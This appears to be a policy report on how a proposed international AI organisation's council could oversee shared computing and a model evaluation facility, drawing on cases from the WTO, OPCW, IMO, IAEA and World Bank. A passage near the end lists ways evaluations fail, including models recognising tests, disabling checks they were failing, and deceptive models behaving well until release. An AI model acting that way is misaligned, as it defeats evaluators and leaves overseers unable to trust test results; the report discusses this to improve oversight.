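In spring 2025 the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that it would seek permission to mine under American law, since the United States is not a party to the convention. Two other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, hold exploration contracts with the Authority. The Council asked the Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations, and told it to give the contractors a fair chance to respond. It later asked the Commission to continue the investigation, with a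 full report due at the July 2026 session, when NORI's contract was also up for extension, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*.

NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining sued the Authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases brought before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international court for the law of the sea. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued temporary orders without deciding who was right. Greenpeace, which campaigns for a moratorium, stressed that the Chamber had not ordered an extension and had directed only that the inquiry and the extension decisions proceed separately under standard due process.

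Two days later the Council approved NORI's extension, as the Commission had recommended. Many members insisted that the approval should not limit any action after the inquiry, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 20 July 2026* (2026). The Council made the decision openly, so the approval did not depend on its silence. Mongabay reported that the Authority had found NORI met all the renewal criteria. Critics objected that NORI's sister company was seeking to mine the same areas outside the Authority's rules.

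The expiry date gave the Council little leverage because the 1994 agreement requires the Council to grant an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. Neither condition concerns the conduct of a sister company. An AI organisation that lets companies use its computers could avoid this problem by making the contract cover affiliated companies. It could then suspend a laboratory whose parent company was using another subsidiary to evade the organisation's safety rules.

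The lawsuits also show that a council has to control contractors fairly as well as firmly. According to EJIL: Talk!, the orders treat effective regulation and fair procedure as parts of the same legal system. Fair procedure is a useful discipline but takes time, so a council that may need to act within days should be able to impose a temporary suspension, followed by a prompt hearing.

### When silence approves and when it rejects

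Any council that reviews another body's decisions needs a rule for what happens if it does nothing. Suppose a subsidiary body of WAICO sends a proposal to the full Council of 38, where a decision takes two-thirds of the votes. If every government votes for or against, the result depends on the default as follows:

| Governments in favour | If silence approves, and rejection needs 26 votes | If silence rejects, and approval needs 26 votes |
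|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fails | Fails |
| 13–25 | Passes | Fails |
| 26–38 | Passes | Passes |

The choice of default matters much more under a two-thirds rule than under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, the default decides every case in which between 13 and 25 governments support the proposal, which is likely to include most controversial cases. If the Council voted by simple majority, the default would matter only in a tie of 19 against 19.

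What happens to proposals the Council does not decide on in time matters even more at WAICO, because its Council holds one plenary session a year. A 60-day period that began after the session would usually end long before the next one. If proposals then passed automatically, the subsidiary body would in effect decide alone for most of the year. If they failed automatically, its work could stop for months. The problem is milder for the Seabed Authority's Council, which met in March and July in 2026. WAICO could start the period only when a session opens, or let governments vote in writing between sessions.

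The right default when the council does not respond depends on the decision, as does the right size of majority. A proposal that is easy to reverse can safely pass without a response. One that is not, such as giving an outside company a copy of a model that the facility is testing, should fail unless the council approves it. In an emergency, a decision can take effect at once and lapse unless the council confirms it, as in the two draft treaties that would restrict AI training.

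A council could also treat a proposal as approved unless, say, five members ask for a vote within 30 days. Uncontroversial business would then pass without a meeting. If five members did ask for a vote, the proposal would need the normal majority in favour. The founders would need to choose this number carefully, because a single member able to demand a vote on everything could bring the body to a halt.

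### Complaints from people outside

Even an attentive council sees only part of what its bodies do. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared regular inspection to a police patrol and a system for hearing complaints to a fire alarm. A complaints system often takes the council less effort because the people affected watch for problems. The World Bank's Inspection Panel is probably the best-known complaints system in an international organisation.

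The bank's board created the Panel in 1993, after years of protest over its support for a dam on the Narmada river in India. An independent review had found that the bank was breaking its own policies on resettlement and the environment. The Panel has three members, who serve a single five-year term and may not work for the bank afterwards. Its basic procedure works like this:

1. Two or more people complain that the bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by failing to follow its own policies.
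2. The bank's management responds, and the Panel checks whether the complaint is eligible.
3. The Panel recommends whether to investigate, and the board decides.
4. The Panel investigates and reports to the board, and management proposes remedies.
5. The board decides what the bank will do.

Complaints can have large effects. The Panel's first case, in 1994, concerned the planned Arun III dam in Nepal, and the bank withdrew from the project the following year. But the board can refuse investigations, and in the early years directors from borrowing countries often resisted them. In 1999 the board agreed to normally authorise investigations without first debating the complaint's merits.

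The Panel cannot order anyone to pay compensation and has no power over the government carrying out a project. In 2000 it found serious failures in how the bank had prepared a plan to resettle about 58,000 people in Qinghai, in western China, on land that Tibetans and Mongols used. China withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the project itself. The complaint held the bank accountable for its conduct but did not necessarily protect the people who lived there. A large AI power could likewise respond to a complaint about a project on shared computers by moving the work to its own data centres.

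A complaints panel for AI would have other difficulties. Villagers can see a dam, but someone whose loan application is rejected by a model may not know which model it was, or that the evaluation facility had approved it. The facility would need to publish a list of the models it had tested and the standards it had used. It would also need written policies from the start, because a panel of this kind compares an organisation's conduct with its own rules.

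### What immunity leaves without a remedy

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Without it, a court in the country that hosts an evaluation facility could order the staff to hand over confidential details of a foreign company's model. But immunity also removes the remedy that an injured person would normally have, which is why the judges in 1954 thought the UN needed a tribunal for its staff.

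That tribunal offered no remedy to people outside the UN. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and nearly 10,000 people died in the epidemic. The UN had agreed by treaty to provide suitable ways to settle private claims against it, but it refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation. American courts then dismissed their lawsuit because the UN was immune from suit.

International organisations that do commercial business may have less protection from lawsuits. Fishermen and farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private lending arm, over a coal-fired power station it had helped finance. The corporation's own complaints office had already criticised its supervision of the project. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that, under the relevant American law, international organisations have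 only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. The plaintiffs still lost, because lower courts found that their case was not based on conduct in the United States.

In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from German courts, partly because the workers who wanted to sue had reasonable alternatives, including an independent appeals board. Keeping immunity while providing such alternatives is a better model for an AI organisation than abolishing immunity. Its council could keep immunity for confidential test data and create a tribunal for contract disputes and for claims by companies that lose business because of a careless evaluation.

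A government worried about open-ended costs could ask for a limit on what the tribunal may award. The General Assembly imposed one on the UN Administrative Tribunal in December 1953, the same day it sent its question to the Court. Compensation could not exceed two years' net base salary unless the Tribunal found the case exceptional and gave reasons.

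## Drift and deadlock in existing organisations

If a council controls its subsidiary bodies too loosely, they may drift, taking on tasks or making rules that its members never agreed to. If it controls them too tightly, a few governments can stop their work, causing deadlock. People who want to keep every decision with a council tend to worry about drift, while those who want separate or expert bodies tend to worry about deadlock. Five recent cases show how each can happen, though none is a controlled test, because no similar organisation faced the same problem under a different rule.

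### The Global Partnership on AI: seats without much say

The Global Partnership on AI is the only one of the five that dealt with AI. Fifteen members founded it in 2020. A council of governments set its direction, and a steering committee included governments and experts. The experts worked in groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The OECD hosted the secretariat.

Two centres, in Paris and Montreal, ran the expert groups. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), France and Canada had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and the centres gave them control of nearly all the substantive work. The other members had seats on the council but felt little ownership of the partnership.

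The partnership was also short of money. To attract members, the founders let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Governments then found it almost impossible to pay a centre that belonged to another government. The budget was unstable and staff left often. According to Brookings, a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. This is very little compared with the cost of computers for training AI, so the members could easily have afforded it.

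The members and the experts also disagreed about the partnership's purpose. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere, and that the partnership should produce practical tools for carrying it out. The experts became frustrated, and the partnership produced few useful results. Governments might have described the experts' ambitions as drift, but nobody had given the experts a clear mandate.

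In July 2024 the OECD announced that the Global Partnership on AI would merge with its own work on AI. The merged body has 44 member countries, is funded by regular dues and voluntary contributions, and has a direct link to the OECD committee that drafts AI recommendations. Two months after the announcement, Brookings predicted that the merged body would be much stronger than its two parts.

There is little evidence yet on whether the forecast was right. In February 2025 the OECD launched a system for AI companies to report how they follow the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the kind of practical result the partnership had struggled to produce. But the OECD was already making such tools before the merger, including a widely used definition of AI, so it might have built this one anyway. The merger did settle who may receive members' money, but it may also have created a new risk of deadlock,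 since the OECD normally decides by mutual agreement.

### The WTO Appellate Body: one member against the rest

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes. It should have seven members, who serve up to two four-year terms, and three of them hear each appeal. Governments have very little control over its rulings, which take effect unless every WTO member, including the one that won the case, agrees to reject them. But appointments to the body require consensus, so a single government can block them.

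The United States complained for years that the WTO's Appellate Body was drifting. It said the judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated their own earlier rulings as binding precedents, and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. Other members shared some of these complaints but thought the body was worth keeping. In theory, three-quarters of WTO members could have corrected a ruling they disliked by adopting an official interpretation of the treaty, but they have never done so.

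From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. Two judges' terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge, too few to hear an appeal. The last judge's term ended a year later. By early 2025 a group of 130 members had proposed more than 80 times to start filling the vacancies, and the United States had refused each time.

The first stage of the WTO's dispute system still works, but a government that loses there can appeal to a court with no judges, and the ruling then never takes effect. Some members, including the European Union and China, agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Some lawyers argued that the members could override the United States by voting on appointments. The members did not try, perhaps because they feared that the United States would leave the organisation.

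The rules for overturning rulings were part of the problem in this case, though accounts usually focus on vetoes. The United States could not realistically overturn a judgment it considered wrong, so it used its one strong control, a veto that could only close the court. An easier way to correct the judges for future cases might have reduced the pressure, but it would not have satisfied a government that objected to binding rulings in general. A simpler safeguard would have been to let judges stay until their successors arrived, as the International Court of Justice does.

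### Chemical weapons: a vote to name the attackers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the treaty banning these weapons. Its inspectors in Syria could establish whether somebody had used them, but not who. A joint investigation with the UN named attackers until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. Britain then proposed that the OPCW's own staff take over naming attackers.

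OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records what happened next:

1. Eleven states requested a special session of the Conference, in which every member has one vote. More than 64 states approved the request, according to Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.
2. In June 2018, 152 states attended. They adopted the agenda by 98 votes to nine.
3. Opponents proposed five amendments to Britain's draft. None received more than 23 votes, and at least 76 states voted against each.
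4. The Conference adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24.

The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106, and passed with 82. Another 26 states abstained, according to SIPRI, a research institute on arms and conflict. If abstentions had counted as votes cast, the decision would have needed 88 votes and would have failed by six. The 82 supporters made up 42% of the OPCW's 193 members.

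The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) gave the staff a fairly narrow task. In Syria, they were to identify the perpetrators of attacks by reporting information about where the weapons came from, and to report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. Elsewhere, they could help identify attackers only if a state investigating a possible attack on its own territory asked them to.

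The losing side said that the Conference had exceeded its powers. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), Russia argued that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame and that only an amendment to the treaty could create one. It also argued that attribution was part of taking coercive measures against states, which only the UN Security Council could do. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh* (2018), Syria said that the decision was political and had no legal basis. India and South Africa also voted against the decision, so the opposition was not limited to Syria's close allies.

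Supporters relied on a clause that lets the Conference decide any matter related to the treaty. This is a broad reading, but Russia's alternative, a treaty amendment, would have let Syria veto an investigation into its own attacks, because an amendment fails if any state votes against it.

Russia was in effect accusing the members, rather than the staff, of drift. Tighter control by the Conference would not have helped, because the Conference made the decision. A government that wants protection from a majority of other governments needs a clear limit in the treaty and somebody independent to interpret it. The chemical weapons treaty allows the OPCW, with the UN General Assembly's permission, to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but the OPCW did not ask for one.

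A Russian and Chinese proposal that November, apparently meant to obstruct the new mandate, failed (Al-Bab, *Syria chemical attacks*, 2018). In April 2020 the investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. A year later the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons, noted that this was the first use of the treaty's sanctions provision, and that opponents did not outnumber supporters in any region. The investigators seem to have stayed within their instructions throughout, although Syria and Russia have never accepted that the instructions were lawful.

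### Shipping emissions: a majority for delay

A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) spent years negotiating the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a global fuel standard for ships and put a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. The committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. Votes are rare at the IMO. Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia, which opposed the plan, demanded this one and lost.

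Approval took a simple majority, while formal adoption needed two-thirds of the parties to the relevant treaty annex present and voting. The April result was 80% in favour, so the same votes would easily have been enough for adoption. DNV's *IMO MEPC 83* also lists half of the world's tonnage as a requirement for adoption, but under the treaty the tonnage test applies afterwards, when states can object to an amendment.

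The committee met again in October 2025 to adopt the framework. By then the United States had campaigned hard against it (Schuler, 2025, *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*). Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the IMO's rules give procedural motions priority, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025). The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* puts the required majority at 54 and lists Greece and Cyprus, two major shipping nations, among the abstainers.

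The adjournment probably did not prevent a successful vote. If the 49 states that wanted to continue had all supported adoption and the 57 that wanted to adjourn had all opposed it, the framework would have been 22 votes short of two-thirds. It would have failed even with the support of all 21 abstainers. These figures are only a rough guide, because some of the 57 may have wanted more time without opposing the rules. But the opponents needed just over a third of the votes to defeat the framework, and they had more than half for postponing it. Postponement spared both sides a final result, and it also held up unrelated measures, including limits on air pollution from ships in the North Atlantic.

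Fear of drift was one reason some states hesitated. King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping* explains that they thought the framework would give the IMO's secretariat a lot of discretion, with too little need for their approval, and that this power might grow. More detailed limits on the secretariat might have won over a few of these states, but would not have satisfied governments that opposed any price on emissions.

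IMO (2025) announced that members would use the year to work towards consensus. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework was still largely intact in September 2026. In November a working group ended without an agreed text, although *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reported that most of the states that spoke still supported the original design. Several delegations now argued that mandatory payments were outside the scope of the treaty annex, much as Russia had argued that attribution was outside the chemical weapons treaty.

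The postponed vote never took place. On 30 November the IMO reassigned the day set aside for the vote to its regular committee meeting, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). That meeting ended on 4 December with an outline for a new legal text, which members will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned.

Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes what supporters of the original framework gave up. That framework had two levels of emissions targets, and ships that missed them would have paid into a fund to help developing countries. The compromise outline starts with a single level, leaves the targets open, and would let companies invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga warned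 that the outline merely postponed the main disputes.

The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that a divided result could have made it harder to write the guidelines and carry out the rules (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a serious argument because the IMO relies on governments to enforce its rules on ships. But World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries may weaken their earlier agreement in pursuit of consensus, and the outline suggests that this has begun.

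Majority voting alone does not prevent deadlock. No state has a veto over the framework, and the committee's rules were the same in April and October 2025, but fewer governments were willing to vote for the framework after a great power had threatened them.

### Iran: a finding that others had to enforce

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and its 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its obligations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and that the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years. Most decisions require a simple majority of the votes cast.

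On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had failed for years to explain traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Nineteen members voted in favour and three against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso). Eleven abstained and two did not vote. It was the board's first such finding against Iran since 2005.

The board reached a clear decision by majority vote on a highly divisive question in world politics. Russia or China could have blocked the finding if the board had needed consensus. This case is good evidence for letting a council judge technical findings by majority, even when great powers disagree.

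The board could do little more. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the IAEA mainly supplies information, and only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Russia and China can veto either. The June resolution deferred a formal report to the Security Council.

Israel attacked Iran the next day. It had planned the attack well before the vote, so the finding should not be treated as the cause. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks and suspended cooperation with its inspectors in early July, so the agency lost much of its access just after using its strongest power.

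UN sanctions on Iran did return that September, through a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal. A participant could complain that Iran had broken its promises, and the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August, and a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the 15 votes. Russia and China called the procedure invalid, but they could not veto the return of sanctions because the negotiators had made it the default if the Council did nothing. The negotiators had to agree on that default ten years earlier, when Russia and China wanted a deal.

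### How many opponents it takes to stop a decision

The table compares four of the cases by the smallest number of opponents that could have blocked the decision, given how many states voted. It leaves out the Global Partnership, whose problems did not depend on a particular vote.

| Decision | Majority required | Result | Opponents needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing WTO appeal judges | Consensus | No appointments since 2017 | 1 |
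| Letting OPCW staff identify attackers | Two-thirds of votes cast | Passed, 82–24 | 36 of 106 |
| Postponing the IMO's emissions rules | More than half of votes cast | Passed, 57–49 | 53 of 106 |
| Finding Iran in breach | More than half of votes cast | Passed, 19–3 | 11 of 22 |

Consensus produced the worst result, while the two organisations that voted on breaches of arms treaties were able to decide. This favours majority voting for findings of fact. Majority voting is less helpful for rules that cost governments money, since the IMO's members used their majority to put off a decision.

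The five cases contain little evidence of staff ignoring their instructions. The WTO's judges come closest, and governments still disagree about whether they did. In the other cases, governments caused most of the trouble by withholding money, pressing one another or refusing to act. But the cases could make drift look rarer than it is, because deadlock in a famous organisation makes the news, while a secretariat that slowly widens its role may attract no attention for years.

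### What comparative studies find

Statistical studies depend less on famous cases. The most detailed measures of control come from Hooghe and Marks's project. According to *How We Apply the Coding Scheme*, the researchers scored 76 organisations for each year they existed from 1950 to 2010, using 34 items such as who drafts the budget and what majority adopts it. They flagged scores where the evidence was thin or coders disagreed.

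These scores describe the written rules of organisations, not how well they work. They also leave out auxiliary bodies that act on a higher body's orders. The main results, including the near-zero correlation between delegation and pooling, are therefore weak evidence of whether a computing consortium would obey its council.

*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) measured the performance of 53 organisations using ratings from five official government evaluations. Lall also surveyed their staff to learn how the organisations worked in practice. An organisation had more autonomy if its officials set the agenda, if no single state could veto decisions, and if it had money from sources other than states.

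Earlier scholars had mostly warned about officials who pursue bigger budgets or follow rules for their own sake. Lall argues that governments are the greater danger, because they create an organisation for a common purpose but are then tempted to use it for national ends. Lall therefore expects organisations to perform better when they have more autonomy in practice, and expects formal autonomy to matter much less because governments often find informal ways around the rules. Lall reports evidence for this argument from a statistical analysis and a comparison of two UN agencies.

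The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme, which delivers food aid, have similar structures. Each has nearly universal membership, about 4,000 staff, and an executive body with roughly a quarter of the members. Yet in ratings of 50 organisations by the British and Australian governments, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average and the FAO the fifth-lowest. Structures this similar can hardly explain the whole difference. The agencies' tasks might explain some of it, since a donor can count meals delivered more easily than it can judge advice on farming.

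Lall found two likely sources of real autonomy. One is a close alliance with outside groups, such as charities or companies, that can resist government pressure. The other is technical work that governments find hard to follow, which makes it harder for them to interfere. An AI evaluation facility would do plenty of technical work, but governments that couldn't follow it would also miss its mistakes. The facility's most obvious outside allies would be the companies whose models it tests.

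The performance ratings may also be biased, because the governments that gave them were donors and may have preferred organisations that shared their priorities. And performance could lead to autonomy, rather than the other way round, if staff of a successful organisation feel more independent or governments leave it alone because it is doing well.

Tana Johnson's *Organizational Progeny* (2014) argues that new international organisations tend to have weaker government controls, such as fewer national vetoes, when officials from older organisations help to design them, as they often do. If WAICO's Secretariat drafts the protocols for new bodies, WAICO's members should expect something similar and read the drafts closely. But the officials may not be the cause, since governments may invite them to help when they already want a more independent body.

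In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) followed 40 organisations from 1950 to 2019 to see whether members' political systems matter for how organisations are designed. Organisations with a broad, open-ended purpose tended to have more majority voting and more access for outside groups when their membership was more democratic. The estimates for delegation were also positive but less precise. In organisations with a specific task, democracy had no relationship with any of the three. The results held in a larger sample of 74 organisations.

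This is mildly encouraging for Huang's design. Autocracies seem to fear open-ended cooperation because it might spread into areas that threaten their hold on power. A body that only shares computers might therefore still be able to use majority voting, even with both democracies and autocracies as members. But few organisations in such a sample do anything as sensitive as testing another country's AI models.

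Research on oversight of AI itself is at a much earlier stage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements, from American rules on sentencing software to the voluntary promises of AI companies, on six qualities such as accountability and resilience. One person made all 36 ratings. The weakest institutions in the sample also tended to oversee the most capable systems, so Rost acknowledges that the study cannot be used to determine whether oversight fails because the AI is too advanced or the institution is too weak.

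### Weak rules and hard problems

Studies of whole organisations have the same difficulty, because states tend to insist on vetoes when a subject is sensitive, and sensitive subjects are hard to agree on under any rule. Organisations with vetoes may therefore achieve less even if the vetoes do no harm.

To see how large the error can be, suppose there are 40 organisations, half with easy tasks and half with hard ones. Whatever the voting rule, 80% of those with easy tasks succeed, compared with 40% of those with hard tasks. States choose majority voting for most of the easy tasks and unanimity for most of the hard ones.

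| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 12 of 15 succeed | 2 of 5 succeed | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Unanimity | 4 of 5 succeed | 6 of 15 succeed | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Majority voting has no effect here, but a researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that it raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Comparing organisations with equally hard tasks would correct the mistake, but nobody has a good measure of how hard it is to limit shipping emissions compared with delivering food.

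The bias can also run the other way. States sometimes set up strong institutions because a problem is very serious, as they did for chemical weapons. If those institutions then struggle, strong rules will look less useful than they are.

Tallberg and Vikberg followed the same organisations over time, which controls for differences between them that never change, such as subject area. But governments usually change the rules around the time of some other event, such as a crisis or a change of government in a leading member state. That event may make the organisation do better or worse, whatever the new rule is.

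## Rules for shared computing and model evaluation

A voting or accountability rule that worked for a satellite or fishing organisation will help an AI organisation only if the two do similar enough work. Sharing computing is fairly similar to sharing satellites, because members can measure what they contribute and use, as Intelsat's members could. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is much less like anything an older organisation does.

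Nuclear technology is the most common comparison for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private companies, is hard to detect and changes quickly. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because finding out why a nuclear rule would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

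### Four ways AI strains the older precedents

Older organisations give governments months to react. Members of the civil aviation agency have about three months to reject a safety standard, and the Seabed Authority's Council normally has 60 days to reject a mining plan. By contrast, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies tend to give outside evaluators days, not weeks, with a new model. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

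In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer evaluation causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluators may test a different version from the one it releases. However long the evaluation takes, a council of governments cannot vote on every model, so it has to vote on rules in advance and let somebody else apply them.

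AI is concentrated in a few companies, which makes oversight easier in one respect because there are few to monitor. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods on one nuclear export-control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the argument would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for huge data centres.

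One government can already cover much of the AI industry with a single agreement. In December 2026 the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). All six are American, and the United States has not joined WAICO. The postal union's express mail cooperative can function if one operator is missing, but an evaluation facility without American models would miss many of the most capable ones.

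Secrecy is also harder to handle than in nuclear inspection. Inspectors protect the secrets of the sites they visit, and AI evaluators must do the same for developers. But evaluators also have to hide their tests from the developers, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*. If the questions leak, later models may learn the answers during training. Canada's industry department recommends withholding a large proportion of each test set for this reason, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

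This makes accountability difficult, because a council can't judge evidence it isn't allowed to see. The test questions would probably become useless if 38 delegations saw them. A small group of security-cleared reviewers could see everything and tell the council whether the work was sound, but most governments would have to trust the reviewers.

Measurement is where the nuclear precedent fits worst. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors can weigh plutonium. AI has no such unit. As Rost points out, a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The score can also be wrong in either direction, for reasons that NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of AI institutes, describes:

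- the evaluators' instructions suit the model badly, so it does worse than it could
- the model has seen the questions in training, so it does better than it should
- the model finds the answers online or disables a check that it was failing
- the model notices signs of a test and behaves differently
- the company supplying the model runs a weakened version of it.

Models that recognise tests are especially worrying, because a deceptive model could behave well until its release. Rost cites research in which models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. That access would give them better evidence but also expose more of the developer's secrets.

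Governments have partly avoided the problem by regulating the amount of computation used in training. Belfield calls this a proxy, which governments use because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. Because computation can at least be counted, the older precedents are a better guide to Huang's computing consortium than to the evaluation facility.

### The national institutes and their network

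Several governments already have institutes that test advanced models, and their main difficulty is getting access. The British institute exists by ministerial decision and has no statutory basis. Rost notes that it cannot demand a model, require changes or block a release, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep new models from the institute. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Companies can change their minds again, so a shared facility that depended on their goodwill could not promise its members regular results.

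The US Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, which doubts the centre's independence from the industry. Its independence from politicians is also in question, because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

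American testing is also hard for other governments to assess. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a WAICO member could not tell from the announcement what a model had to do to pass.

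The network that published the guide has ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In 2025, Britain, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Rost wrote that because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing, the network increasingly coordinated in name only. But the United States is still a member, and the guide builds partly on an American draft.

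The guide advises evaluators to try a few questions by hand, use perhaps 70% to 80% of the set to improve their instructions to the model, and keep the rest for the final result. If they don't hold questions back, they may fit their method to the questions and overestimate the model. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, or how to test AI agents, safeguards and the way a model tends to behave. These are the hardest subjects for a body that has to warn governments of danger. The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

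Members also limit what they share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the two institutes share some kinds of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said that the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. If ten mostly friendly governments are this careful, governments would probably share even less with a facility open to all of WAICO.

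China is not in the network, but Kenya is, and it has also signed WAICO's Agreement. A separate Chinese-led testing system could therefore develop, with a few countries belonging to both it and the network. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh already saw signs of fragmentation in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for China's World Internet Conference, and called for a framework centred on the UN.

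### The computing body: an illustration

Suppose that all 38 founding members have joined WAICO. Twelve of them pay for shared computers, and one of the twelve pays 40% of the cost. The same twelve set up the evaluation facility. Supporters of the four views have not written rules for these bodies, but their arguments suggest some:

- Supporters of equal votes would give the decisions to the full council, where two-thirds is 26 votes, and have the Secretariat apply them.
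- Supporters of weighted votes would use a small board of contributors, with vetoes for leading powers over model testing. As at Intelsat, the full council could not overturn the board's decisions.
- Under Huang's approach, the twelve participants would decide under a protocol, and the council could reverse only what it had reserved.
- Supporters of expert bodies would leave money and membership to the participating governments and give technical decisions to specialists.

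Admission matters most to states that cannot afford to contribute. They would be members from the start if all states had equal votes, but a board of contributors could keep them out indefinitely. A protocol with published admission conditions is a reasonable compromise if the council can overturn an unfair refusal.

Rules for allocating computing time are easier to settle, because a council has no reason to vote on each project. Supporters of equal voting would want a yearly formula that favours poorer members, and contributors would want time in proportion to their payments. A protocol could combine the two approaches by reserving, say, 10% of the time for states outside the body. Specialists could rank the research proposals within each share by merit.

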